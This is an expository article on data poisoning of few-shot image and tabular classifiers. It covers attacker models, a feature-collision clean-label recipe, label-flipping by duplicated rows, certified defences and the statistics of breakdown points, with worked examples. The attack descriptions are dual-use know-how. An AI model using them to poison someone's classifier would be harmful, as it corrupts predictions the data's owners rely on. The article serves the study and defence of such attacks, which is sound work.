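# Breakdown Points and the Number of Poisoned Support Samples a Few-Shot Classifier Can Tolerate

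## Few-shot classification and poisoned support sets

Few-shot classification is the task of labelling new inputs from a handful of labelled examples per class. It suits problems where examples are scarce, such as rare species or uncommon diseases, and it works because a large pretrained model supplies most of what the classifier needs. With so few examples, each one has a lot of influence, so someone who tampers with one or two may be able to choose the label that a later input receives. Computer scientists call this data poisoning.

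Suppose a wildlife warden wants to sort camera-trap photographs into stoats and weasels, and has five labelled photographs of each. Ten photographs are far too few to train an image model from scratch, so the warden uses a pretrained model, called an encoder, that turns each photograph into a feature vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Photographs with similar content tend to get similar vectors. Common encoders in this literature include CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million images. An encoder is frozen if its parameters do not change during the task.

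The ten labelled photographs form the support set. A task with C classes and K support samples per class is called C-way K-shot, so the warden's task is 2-way 5-shot. Using the same number of samples for each class is a convention. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a support set gathered at random would follow the class frequencies of its source data. If weasels were the more common animal in the warden's area, most of the photographs would then show weasels.

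### Two standard classifiers

The simplest classifier averages. For each class c it computes the mean of the feature vectors of that class's support samples,

m(c) = (1/K) Σᵢ g(xᵢ),

where g is the encoder and the sum runs over the K support samples xᵢ of class c. A new photograph u receives the label of the class whose mean lies nearest, that is, the c for which the distance ‖g(u) − m(c)‖ is smallest. This is the nearest class mean. Papers often call it a prototypical network, or ProtoNet, after a method that also trains the encoder with this rule in mind.

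In *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026), the classifier's average accuracy over 45 combinations of dataset and encoder rises from 40.9% with one photograph per class to 61.5% with four and 71.3% with sixteen.

The other standard method is the linear probe. It gives each class a weight vector w(c) and a constant b(c), scores a photograph by w(c)·g(u) + b(c), and picks the class with the highest score. An optimiser fits the weights and constants to the labelled feature vectors of the support set while the encoder stays frozen. If the distance is Euclidean, expanding its square shows that the nearest class mean also picks the highest linear score, with weights 2m(c) and constant −‖m(c)‖². The two methods differ in how the support set determines the weights. A stoat photograph affects only the stoat mean under the nearest class mean, but a linear probe fits all the classes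 together, so one photograph can shift the weights of every class.

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) compares the first certified defence of few-shot classifiers with two baselines, class means and a linear probe. Neither baseline has a guarantee against poisoning. On CLIP features of bird photographs, building the classifier took about 9 milliseconds with class means and 112 with a linear probe.

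### What the attacker can do

Wang and colleagues assume a worst case in which the attacker knows the clean support set, the classification method and its settings, and the encoder's parameters. The attacker can replace up to T support samples with anything, but each class must still have K samples because the user sets that number. The attacker cannot change the encoder or the test photograph.

A poisoned sample is a support sample whose content or label the attacker has replaced. It may be a photograph of a weasel labeled "stoat", or a real stoat photograph with altered pixels. A proof that allows arbitrary replacement covers both.

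The meaning of T depends on the type of attack. In a Group Attack, the attacker replaces up to T samples in total, wherever they do the most harm. In an Individual Attack, the attacker replaces up to T samples in every class, or up to C × T in all. For the warden, T = 2 allows two bad photographs out of ten under a Group Attack and four under an Individual Attack. In a 15-way 15-shot task with T = 7, a Group Attack can replace 7 of the 225 samples and an Individual Attack can replace 105.

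A guarantee against Individual Attacks of size T also holds for Group Attacks of size T, since T replacements in total cannot put more than T into one class, but the converse fails. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) count the total in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, so readers comparing tolerances across papers need to check whether T is a per-class limit or a total.

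### Why a correctly labelled photograph can mislead

A weasel labelled "stoat" is easy to spot in a support set of ten photographs. A clean-label attack is harder to spot because every label is correct and only the pixels have been changed. It works because the classifier compares feature vectors rather than the photographs themselves, and a change too small to see can move a feature vector a long way.

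Wang and colleagues describe one recipe, feature collision. The attacker takes a support photograph x of the class that the test photograph u should wrongly receive, and looks for a small change δ that minimises

‖g(x + δ) − g(u)‖ + λ‖δ‖.

The first term moves the altered photograph's features toward those of the test photograph. The second keeps the change small, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The result still looks like a weasel and carries the label "weasel", but the encoder gives it features close to those of the test photograph, which shows a stoat.

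An example with invented numbers shows the effect on the nearest class mean. Suppose a test photograph of a stoat lies 7 units from the stoat mean and 10 from the weasel mean. If one of the five weasel photographs, previously at the weasel mean, now collides with the test photograph, the weasel mean moves a fifth of the way towards it, to a distance of 8, and the label doesn't change. A second collision reduces the distance to 6, and the stoat is classified as a weasel. Instead of making a second collision, the attacker can push a single stoat photograph 6 units directly away from the test photograph, which moves the stoat mean out to 8.2 and also changes the label. The effect on a linear probe is harder to calculate but similar, since the optimiser now has to fit the label "weasel" at a point where stoats lie.

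Inspecting the images carefully does little to solve the problem. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered features but unchanged labels, which is close to chance.

### How much damage a few samples do

The most recent measurement used tables rather than photographs. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) attacked TabICL and TabPFN, two pretrained models that label a new table row from a set of labelled rows, without training on the task. For each test row, the attack overwrote one to five randomly chosen labelled rows with exact copies of the test row under the wrong label. Averaged over 30 datasets, one copy flipped 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three copies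 flipped almost all of them. The same copies with the true label flipped only one prediction in the entire study, so the false label caused the flips, not the duplication. Performance on the other test rows barely changed, so an owner who monitored only overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

The labelled sets held between 432 and 2,400 rows, so even five copies made up at most 1.2% of the data, far less than one photograph in ten. Still, the result does not carry over directly to the warden. An exact copy with a false label is the crudest form of the attack, and a check for duplicates would catch it. The two models also process the labelled rows and the test row together, unlike a frozen encoder.

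In Alparslan's comparison with conventional classifiers, one copy flipped 98.7% of the correct predictions of a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) but only 1.8% of those of a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier like the linear probe. The 1.8% is little reassurance for few-shot classification, because it describes one bad row among hundreds, not one among five or ten. But the two methods differed this much on identical poisoned data, so the share of bad samples alone predicts rather little.

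In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) made barely visible changes to 20% of the support images in every class. The classifier they attacked compared features with class means but also adapted its encoder to each task. Its accuracy fell sharply, even on test images they had not used to design the attack. The attack was much less effective when they crafted the changes on one encoder and tried them on another, even with half the support set altered. An attacker who has to guess the encoder is therefore considerably weaker than one who knows it, though guessing may not be hard when so many users download the same few models.

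Some attacks work poorly on small support sets. In *Does Few-Shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues tried six established backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden rule that is triggered by a special pattern in the test image. On a 5-way 5-shot task, none of the six combined a high success rate with normal accuracy on clean images. They were also conspicuous, because one bad image per class is a fifth of the support set. The attack that worked was the team's own, and it made imperceptible changes to every image in the support set.

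### When the threat is realistic

All of this assumes that the attacker can tamper with the support set. If the warden took the ten photographs and kept them on a private disk, the attacker could not reach them, and Wang and colleagues concede this point for small sets from a trusted source. The threat becomes real when the examples come from strangers, through an image search, user uploads, or a shared database that many people can write to. Few-shot users are prone to this because they lack data. Liu and colleagues expect practitioners who cannot collect enough trusted images to knowingly settle for risky ones. Adding poisoned images to a web collection need not be hard. Han and colleagues cite a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset by buying expired domains that its links still pointed to.

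Many defences compare suspect data with a trusted reference set, but the user's belief that this set is clean can be wrong. Han and colleagues report that the performance of five representative defences of this type collapsed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. One of them performed worse than random guessing with a single poisoned image among 100.

### Surviving attacks and proving a bound

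The empirical evidence for those five defences is that they withstood the attacks their designers tried. A different attack, or one designed with the defence in mind, may still succeed. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes certified defences as ones that bound how many training examples an adversary has to modify before a prediction changes. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) formally define a prediction as robust if its label is the same for every corrupted version of the data that the attacker could produce.

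For the warden, the set contains every support set that differs from the current one in at most T photographs, under either the Group or the Individual count. If a proof shows that a test photograph keeps its label with all of these support sets, T is a certified poisoning size for that photograph. Other test photographs may have a smaller certified size, or none.

The warden's set may already be poisoned. The certificate is still useful, because it covers every set that can be made from the present one by replacing at most T photographs. If the clean set is one of these, it would have produced the same label.

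A classifier's prediction can be certified even if it is wrong on clean data, so researchers report certified accuracy at T, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified poisoning size is at least T. This is a lower bound on accuracy under any permitted attack, whereas accuracy measured under one particular attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The guarantee covers only the permitted changes, so a certificate for a few replaced support samples does not cover the backdoor attack of Liu and colleagues, which alters the whole support set and the test image.

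A certificate can't rely on checking infinitely many support sets, so it needs a classifier whose response to bad samples has a computable limit. Wang and colleagues build one by discarding the largest and smallest distances in each class before averaging. This technique comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. Robust statistics measures tolerance by the breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of a sample whose replacement can move an estimate arbitrarily far. A certificate, however, must guarantee that the label stays the same, which is not obviously equivalent to the estimate staying finite, so we need to ask whether an estimator's breakdown point tells us how many poisoned support samples the classifier tolerates.

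## The breakdown point and the one-half ceiling

An estimator is a rule T that turns data into a number or a vector, such as the mean of the warden's five stoat feature vectors. Statisticians have defined the breakdown point of an estimator in more than one way, and the definitions differ in how the data may be corrupted. A single feature is enough to explain them, so suppose for now that the encoder turns each photograph into one number.

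### Three ways to describe bad data

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model in which most observations come from a distribution F and a share ε come from somewhere else. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, writes the resulting contamination neighbourhood as the set of all distributions

(1 − ε)F + εH,

with one fixed ε and any distribution H whatsoever. The neighbourhood describes data, not an estimator, and ε fixes only the expected share of bad observations. If ε is 0.2 and the five stoat photographs are independent draws, the warden should expect one bad photograph, but about 6% of such sets contain three or more.

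Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point itself in his doctoral thesis of 1968 and published a slight variant in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). He started from a distribution P and looked for the smallest disturbance of P that can send the estimate anywhere. In the notation of Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, the breakdown point of T at P is

ε*(T, P) = inf { ε > 0 : sup D(T(P), T(Q)) = ∞ }.

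The supremum is over every distribution Q that is closer to P than ε, and D is the distance between two estimates. Hampel measured how close distributions are with the Prohorov distance, which is small when a small share of the data moves any distance and the rest moves only slightly. His definition therefore covers rounding errors as well as gross mistakes.

David Donoho and Huber popularised a version for finite samples in 1983. They start from an actual sample x of n observations and define the breakdown point as

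(1/n) · min { k : sup |T(x) − T(y)| = ∞ },

where y runs over all samples that differ from x in at most k places. No probability enters. Whoever does the replacing may look at the sample first, pick the k observations whose loss does most harm, and put any values in their place. This is close to what the attacker of Wang and colleagues may do within one class, so the replacement version is the natural one for a support set.

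Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, wrote that he never felt the need for a general finite-sample definition of the breakdown point, because he found asymptotic results more informative, provided that somebody interprets them for finite samples. With only five photographs per class, most of the effort goes into that interpretation.

### The mean, the median and the trimmed mean

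Authors disagree on whether to report the smallest fraction of replacements that breaks an estimator or the largest fraction that it survives. Davies and Gather report the smallest breaking fraction, as in the formula above. Loh reports the largest tolerated fraction, and so do the lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003). The median of five values has a breakdown point of 3/5 by the first convention and 2/5 by the second. Under the first convention, the number of bad observations tolerated is always one fewer than the number that breaks the estimator, so reading 3/5 as "survives three bad photographs out of five" overstates the tolerance by one, a large error in a set this small.

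Suppose the five stoat values are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with mean 4. If an attacker replaces the 6 with 1,000, the mean jumps to 202.8. The mean tolerates no replacements, because a single large enough value can move it arbitrarily far in a sample of any size.

The median is also 4, and it stays at 4 after the same replacement. The attacker can raise it by replacing the smallest values instead. Replacing 2 and 3 with 1,000 leaves 4, 5, 6, 1,000 and 1,000, whose median is 6. Two replacements cannot raise the median above 6, because at most two of the five values can then exceed 6. With three replacements, the attacker can make the median arbitrarily large. In general, the median tolerates ⌊(n−1)/2⌋ replacements, which is two for n = 5 and four for n = 10.

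A trimmed mean removes the K′ smallest and K′ largest values and averages the rest. By a theorem in the lecture notes, the j-th smallest of n values tolerates min(j − 1, n − j) replacements. The smallest value left after trimming ranks K′ + 1 and the largest ranks n − K′, so each tolerates exactly K′ replacements. The values between them then stay bounded too, and so does the average. If the attacker sends K′ + 1 values to infinity, trimming removes only K′ of them, and the remaining one sends the average to infinity.

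| Estimator | n = 5: tolerated | n = 5: breakdown point | n = 10: tolerated | n = 10: breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/10 |
| Trimmed mean, K′ = 1 | 1 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/10 |
| Trimmed mean, K′ = 2 | 2 | 3/5 | 2 | 3/10 |
| Trimmed mean, K′ = 4 | – | – | 4 | 5/10 |
| Median | 2 | 3/5 | 4 | 5/10 |

Removing K′ = 2 values from each end of a sample of five leaves only the median. Removing K′ = 4 from each end of a sample of ten leaves the two middle values, whose average is the median. Under Hampel's definition, the breakdown point is 0 for the mean, 1/2 for the median, and α for a trimmed mean that removes a share α of the values from each end.

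These three estimators have the same breakdown point at every sample of a given size, but others do not. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give an example with the median absolute deviation, which measures spread as the median distance from the median. Five of their eleven values are 1.3. Changing one other value to 1.3 makes more than half the sample identical, so the estimated spread drops to zero, which statisticians count as breakdown for a measure of spread. With eleven distinct values, it would take five replacements. A camera trap that fires in bursts produces near-identical photographs, so the warden could have a similar problem.

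### Why one half is the limit

An estimator T is translation-equivariant if adding the same amount a to every observation adds a to the estimate, so that T(x + a) = T(x) + a. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property. It is a natural requirement for a class centre, since shifting every feature vector by the same amount, including the test photograph's, should not change any label.

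No translation-equivariant estimator can tolerate the replacement of half its sample. To see why, take n = 10 and suppose some estimator T tolerates any five replacements, so that its estimate always stays within a finite distance M of the original estimate T(x).

1. Choose a shift a larger than 2M. Build a mixed sample y by keeping the first five observations and adding a to the last five.
2. The samples y and x differ in five places, so T(y) lies within M of T(x).
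3. Subtract a from every observation in y. The last five return to their original values and the first five are now off by a. So y − a also differs from x in five places, and T(y − a) lies within M of T(x).
4. By equivariance, T(y − a) = T(y) − a. So T(y) lies within M of T(x) and also within M of T(x) + a. These two points are more than 2M apart, so this is impossible.

The mixed sample consists of two identical clusters, and it is impossible to tell from the sample which one is original. For odd n, the attacker must replace the larger half, which is three photographs out of five. Every translation-equivariant estimator therefore breaks after at most ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ replacements and tolerates at most ⌊(n−1)/2⌋, the number the median tolerates. The same argument applies to vectors. Davies and Gather find the basic idea in Huber's 1981 textbook and think Hampel clearly knew it by 1975.

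The proof needs an exact shifted copy of half the sample, which troubled Davies and Gather. They considered the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ, which breaks every translation-equivariant estimator as λ grows. If the fourth value is 1.51 + λ instead, the two halves have slightly different spacing, and someone could write an equivariant rule that identifies the original half by its spacing and does not break down. The median still breaks down, so in their view equivariance alone does not explain why one half describes the median so well. Hampel guessed that the contrived rule would have a breakdown point of only 0.005 under his own definition, because the Prohorov distance also counts tiny shifts in the data. An attacker who knows the clean support set and can choose the features freely, though, has no reason to make the copy inexact.

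Davies and Gather also extended the ceiling from shifts to other groups of transformations. Consider the transformations that, applied over and over, carry every possible estimate off to infinity. Let Δ be the largest share of the sample that one of these transformations leaves in place. Then an estimator that is equivariant under the group has a breakdown point of at most

⌊(n − nΔ + 1)/2⌋ / n.

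The attacker needs to replace only about half of the points that move. A shift moves every point, so Δ = 0 and the bound is the one-half ceiling again. For a measure of spread, the relevant transformations include stretching the data about a fixed point, which leaves any values at that point in place. In the sample with five values of 1.3, Δ is 5/11, so no equivariant measure of spread can have a breakdown point above 3/11.

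Without equivariance, the breakdown point can reach 1. A rule that always returns 4 never breaks down, and the smallest absolute value in a sample stays bounded as long as one clean observation remains. Davies and Gather give a more serious example, a least-squares slope cut off at −n and n, where n is the sample size. The estimate cannot leave that range, so its breakdown point is 1, yet on clean data it still converges to the true slope as n grows. An estimator built from features of bounded length has a breakdown point of 1 for the same reason, but this does not make it more accurate.

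Davies and Gather concluded that comparing breakdown points is useful only among equivariant estimators, and they knew of no proof of a ceiling below 1 for reasonable estimators that did not use equivariance. Hampel disagreed with the principle. His definition does not require equivariance, and he had in mind correlation coefficients, which lack that structure. He conceded that breakdown points without equivariance had not become popular.

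### Five photographs and hundreds of features

The simplest way to extend the median to feature vectors is to take the median of each feature separately. This tolerates ⌊(n−1)/2⌋ replacements because each feature does, but the answer depends on the direction of the axes. The geometric median avoids this. It is the point μ that minimises the sum of the distances to the observations,

‖x₁ − μ‖ + … + ‖xₙ − μ‖,

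and Davies and Gather point out that it reaches the one-half ceiling in any number of dimensions.

The reason is that each observation pulls μ towards itself with the same force, however far away it is, and at the minimum the forces cancel. Suppose an attacker has replaced m of the n observations and the clean ones all lie in a ball of radius r. If μ were far outside the ball, the n − m clean observations would all pull in nearly the same direction, and fewer than n/2 replacements could not balance them. Working out the angles shows that the distance R from μ to the centre of the ball satisfies

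R ≤ r(n − m) / √(n(n − 2m)).

For five photographs, this is 1.03r with one replacement and 1.34r with two. The formula does not include the number of features, although r is usually larger when there are more features.

A stricter requirement is affine equivariance, T(Ax + b) = A·T(x) + b for every invertible matrix A and every vector b. An affine-equivariant estimator gives equivalent answers when the features are rescaled or mixed into new ones. The geometric median is equivariant under shifts and rotations but not under stretching. According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), statisticians can fix this in low and moderate dimensions by estimating the location and the shape of the data together. If observations outnumber features, an estimator can be affine equivariant without losing much robustness. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) reports such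 estimators that remain informative until almost 50% of the observations have been replaced.

Affine equivariance severely limits the breakdown point when there are few observations. Davies and Gather take three points at the corners of a triangle in the plane. For any two corners, there is an affine map that swaps them and fixes the third, so the sample as a whole is unchanged. An affine-equivariant estimate must therefore be fixed by all these maps, and the only such point is the mean of the corners. If one corner moves towards infinity, the points still form a triangle, so the estimate is still their mean and goes to infinity too. Replacing one of the three points can therefore break every affine-equivariant estimator. In k dimensions, the same argument with k + 1 corners limits the breakdown point to 1/(k + 1).

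The warden's five feature vectors, with several hundred features each, almost always form the corners of such a figure, a simplex, inside a four-dimensional slice of the feature space. Affine maps that stretch the remaining dimensions rule out any estimate outside the slice, and the swaps rule out everything inside it except the mean. So with five photographs, every affine-equivariant estimator is the mean, and one bad photograph breaks it. *Some facts about functionals of location and scatter* contains a related theorem that holds for any sample size. It shows that in two or more dimensions, the mean is the only affine-equivariant estimator that also respects singular maps, which flatten the space.

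Covariance matrices, which some classifiers use to rescale distances, are no easier to protect. An affine map can stretch the space while leaving a hyperplane fixed, and any k points in k dimensions lie on a hyperplane. Davies and Gather's bound for affine-equivariant covariance estimates is therefore at most ⌊(n − k + 1)/2⌋/n. For five photographs with four features each, this limit is 1/5. With five or more features, the bound is zero because no invertible affine-equivariant estimate exists.

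Hampel recalled that in 1976 Maronna found a limit of about one over the dimension on the breakdown point of well-behaved equivariant estimators. Statisticians then put much effort into reaching 50% with estimators that Hampel called "pathological". He thought it more reasonable to give up exact equivariance, since gross errors often affect single coordinates, which also breaks equivariance. Giving it up loses little when the encoder is frozen. The nearest class mean uses Euclidean distance, which already depends on the scale of each feature, so the classifier gains nothing from a class centre that is equivariant to more than shifts and rotations.

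### Badly wrong without breaking down

An estimate that has not broken down can still be far from the truth. The maximum-bias curve gives the largest error that each share of contamination can cause, and the breakdown point marks only where that curve becomes infinite.

Loh derives the curve for the median when the clean data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the worst case all the contamination lies far out on one side. Half of all the data must lie below the median b, and only clean data do, so (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the share of clean data below b. The maximum bias is therefore

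b(ε) = Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) ).

This is 0.14 standard deviations at 10% contamination, 0.43 at 25%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%.

No translation-equivariant estimator has a smaller worst-case bias in large samples. Loh proves this with another shifting argument. For any ε below one half, Huber's neighbourhood contains two distributions that are identical except that one is shifted by 2b. An equivariant estimator's answers for the two therefore differ by 2b. The clean data have the same centre in both cases, so at least one answer is wrong by b or more.

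Hampel intended the breakdown point to accompany a simpler approximation of the maximum bias, a straight line whose slope comes from the effect of a tiny amount of contamination. By his rule of thumb, the line is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable at half of it. For the median, the line gives 0.16 at 12.5% contamination, where the true maximum bias is 0.18, and 0.31 at 25%, where it is 0.43. The line underestimates the bias at both levels, so the rule is somewhat optimistic here.

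With five photographs, an attacker can move the median further than Loh's formula predicts. If the attacker replaces the m smallest values with huge ones, the median moves up m places in the original order. For five draws from the same normal distribution, this moves it by an average of 0.50 standard deviations with one replacement and 1.16 with two. Loh's formula gives 0.32 and 0.97 for the same shares, 20% and 40%. Most of the difference arises because Huber's contamination replaces values at random, while an attacker can choose to replace the clean values that kept the median low.

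Small errors also add up across features. One bad feature vector can be extreme in every feature at once, so the same contamination can shift each of k feature medians by b, which moves the vector of medians by b√k. With 512 features, 10% contamination can move this vector by 3.2, although no single median moves by more than 0.14.

Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that a whole family of estimators shares the median's breakdown point of one half. These estimators limit the effect of distant observations without discarding them. Because they all have the same breakdown point, choosing among them requires another criterion, such as bias or accuracy on clean data.

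Huber came to think that some people made too much of high breakdown points, especially in regression, and that his 1983 paper with Donoho had contributed to this. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) called "uncritical insistence" on a breakdown point close to 50% "just as foolish" as uncritical use of a procedure with one below 5%. The warden has few options between these extremes, because one photograph is already a fifth of the class. On clean, normally distributed data, a trimmed mean of five values with K′ = 1 has a variance about 14% higher than the ordinary mean, and the median has one about 43% higher. Tolerating one bad photograph therefore adds fairly little variance. Tolerating a second adds about twice as much again, which is worthwhile only if the warden has some reason to expect two.

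## Why a label can change before the estimate breaks down

A classifier that scores each class by the median of five values can change a label when two photographs in a class are bad, even though the median tolerates two replacements. Replying to Davies and Gather in *The Annals of Statistics*, Tyler (2005) warned that the usual reading of a breakdown point, "the proportion of bad data a statistical method can tolerate", can mislead.

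In common few-shot classifiers, a label can change before any estimate has broken down, and an estimate can stay bounded even when it no longer carries information about the clean photographs.

### Features of length 1

Many few-shot classifiers divide each feature vector by its length before comparing it with others, so that every vector has length 1. For two such vectors a and b,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2a·b.

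Since a·b lies between −1 and 1, the distance lies between 0 (same direction) and 2 (opposite directions). Even an attacker with complete control of a support sample cannot place it more than 2 away from the test photograph.

An estimate that must lie in [0, 2] cannot diverge, so its breakdown point is 1. This holds for the median distance, the mean distance, and even the distance to a single photograph. Davies and Gather made the same point about location estimates in general, which can reach a breakdown point of 1 if the range of possible values is known in advance. The one-half ceiling does not apply here because shifting all the feature vectors would change their lengths.

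In another of the replies, He (2005) wrote that he tends to suspect a misuse of the notion when someone claims a breakdown point of 1, and advised statisticians to remember "the spirit, not the letter" of any definition.

The limited range restricts how far an estimate can move. Replacing m of K vectors of length 1 moves their mean by at most 2m/K, because each replaced vector moves by at most 2 and has a weight of 1/K. For the warden's five stoats, each bad photograph can move the mean by up to 0.4, which is a lot when no two vectors can be more than 2 apart.

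### A linear probe with a penalty

The weights of a linear probe have no natural limit, but the usual way of fitting them creates one. The optimiser minimises

L(W, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ‖W‖²,

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the label of sample i, ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

1. If all weights and constants are zero, every class has the same score and therefore probability 1/C. The loss is then log C.
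2. The optimiser's solution has a loss no higher than this.
3. The first term of the loss is never negative, so λ‖W‖² ≤ log C.

The squared weights therefore never sum to more than (log C)/λ. This bound doesn't depend on the data, so it holds even if the attacker replaces the whole support set. With two classes and λ = 0.01, the sum is at most 69.3 and the length of W is at most 8.3. The differences between the constants are also bounded if the features have length 1 and every class keeps a sample. A very large difference would give some sample's label a tiny probability and push the loss above log C.

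The penalised probe thus has a breakdown point of 1. Now suppose an attacker swaps the labels of all ten photographs. The optimiser finds the same two weight vectors as before, but with the class names exchanged. The sum of squares is unchanged, but the probe now mislabels every stoat and weasel it previously classified correctly.

Without a penalty on the weights, the probe would fail even on clean data. With ten photographs and several hundred features, a hyperplane can almost always separate the classes, and the optimiser can then lower the loss forever by making the weights larger. Davies and Gather prevented this in logistic regression by penalising the samples' scores instead of the weights. With k features and n samples, their version has a breakdown point of 1 − k/n. The proof requires more samples than features, so it does not help the warden.

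A support vector machine is a linear classifier that seeks a wide gap between two classes. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda, 2014) studies a version that discards the worst-fitting share μ of the training samples. It defines the breakdown point as the largest share of samples that can be replaced while the classifier stays bounded. For bounded features, this equals μ, provided that μ < r/2 and ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ), where r is the smaller class's share of the data and ν is a second setting of the algorithm. With five photographs of stoats and five of weasels, r is 1/2, so μ must be below 1/4, which allows two bad photographs out of ten.

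One experiment tested the inequality on 200 points arranged in two spirals, replacing some points with random outliers and recording the worst of 30 runs at each setting. With a curved boundary, the weights became large where the inequality failed, and the test error approached 0.5, the same as random guessing. The breakdown point predicted the classifier's usefulness well in this case. With a straight boundary, the error was also high at settings where the weights stayed bounded, because no straight line separates two spirals.

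Whether the weights are bounded can also depend on how the penalty is written. Kanamori and colleagues point out that a related algorithm, with suitable settings, is equivalent to theirs. That algorithm uses a penalty like the probe's, so with fixed settings its weights stay bounded on any data. Two algorithms can therefore have different breakdown points even if they draw the same boundary on a given training set, and a photograph's label depends only on which side of that boundary it falls.

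### Ten distances worked by hand

Suppose a classifier computes the distances from a test photograph to the five support photographs of each class, scores the class by their median or mean, and picks the class with the lower score. For one photograph of a stoat, let the distances be

- stoat: 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7
- weasel: 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1.

The features have length 1, so the attacker can set a replaced distance to any value from 0 to 2. Raising a distance never lowers a median or a mean, so the best attack replaces the smallest stoat distances with 2, the largest weasel distances with 0, or some of each.

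| Replacements | Medians: stoat, weasel | Label | Means: stoat, weasel | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.9 | stoat | 0.50, 0.88 | stoat |
| 1 stoat | 0.6, 0.9 | stoat | 0.84, 0.88 | stoat |
| 1 weasel | 0.5, 0.8 | stoat | 0.50, 0.66 | stoat |
| 1 of each | 0.6, 0.8 | stoat | 0.84, 0.66 | weasel |
| 2 stoats | 0.7, 0.9 | stoat | 1.16, 0.88 | weasel |
| 2 weasels | 0.5, 0.6 | stoat | 0.50, 0.46 | weasel |
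| 2 of each | 0.7, 0.6 | weasel | 1.16, 0.46 | weasel |
| 3 stoats | 2.0, 0.9 | weasel | 1.46, 0.88 | weasel |

With medians, any two replacements leave the label unchanged, but three in the stoat class change it. The resistance under a Group Attack is therefore 2, which matches the median's classical tolerance. Under an Individual Attack, two replacements per class are enough to change the label, so the resistance is only 1 per class. Neither median has broken down when the label changes, because their values, 0.7 and 0.6, are both clean distances from the original lists.

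With five photographs per class, two replacements in each class raise the stoat median to the largest clean stoat distance and lower the weasel median to the smallest clean weasel distance. The label survives only if the stoat median is still smaller. In this example the label changes because the clean stoat and weasel distances overlap slightly. If every weasel distance were 0.35 smaller, the weasel median would be 0.55 and a single bad stoat photograph would change the label, even though the median would still tolerate two replacements.

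The opposite happens with the mean, whose classical tolerance is 0 even though the label survives any single replacement. The stoat distances sum to 2.5 and the weasel distances to 4.4, a gap of 1.9, and the worst single replacement narrows it by only 1.7. Two well-placed replacements can always change the label, and one in each class is enough, so the resistance is 1 under a Group Attack and 0 under an Individual Attack.

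Each replacement can change a sum by at most 2. If the class means differ by a margin Δ, then m replacements in total cannot change the label as long as 2m < KΔ. With sixteen photographs per class and the same margin of 0.38, three replacements cannot change the label. The share of bad photographs that the mean tolerates therefore depends on the margin.

If distances were unlimited, the classical tolerance would be an upper limit on the resistance, because one more replacement than the stoat score tolerates could push it above any weasel score. Once the distances have a maximum, the breakdown point bounds the resistance in neither direction. The numbers above are pessimistic if no real photograph has features at a distance of 2 from the test photograph, since the attacker then can't move the score as far.

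### Breakdown when nothing can diverge

Statisticians have proposed several definitions of breakdown for estimates with a limited range. Müller's *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points* gives one that goes back to a 1986 textbook by Hampel and colleagues. An estimator breaks down when no compact set in the interior of the parameter space contains all the estimates that the attacker can produce. A score between 0 and 2 therefore breaks down only when the attacker can push it arbitrarily close to 0 or 2.

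The median of five distances then breaks down after three replacements, as it does without a limit. The mean breaks down only after all five are replaced, because if even one clean distance of 0.7 remains, the mean cannot rise above (4 × 2 + 0.7)/5 = 1.74. By this definition, the mean is more robust than the median, although the label in the example changes sooner with the mean.

Tyler instead replaced infinity with the largest possible bias. He studied principal components, the directions in which data vary most, and the most a direction can change is a right angle. For the scores in the example, the largest possible bias is a move to 2, so the counts are again three and five.

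| What the attacker must achieve | Replacements, median | Replacements, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, with unlimited distances | 3 | 1 |
| Divergence, with distances in [0, 2] | impossible | impossible |
| A score at the edge of [0, 2] | 3 | 5 |
| A changed label in the example, in total | 3 | 2 |
| A changed label in the example, per class | 2 | 1 |

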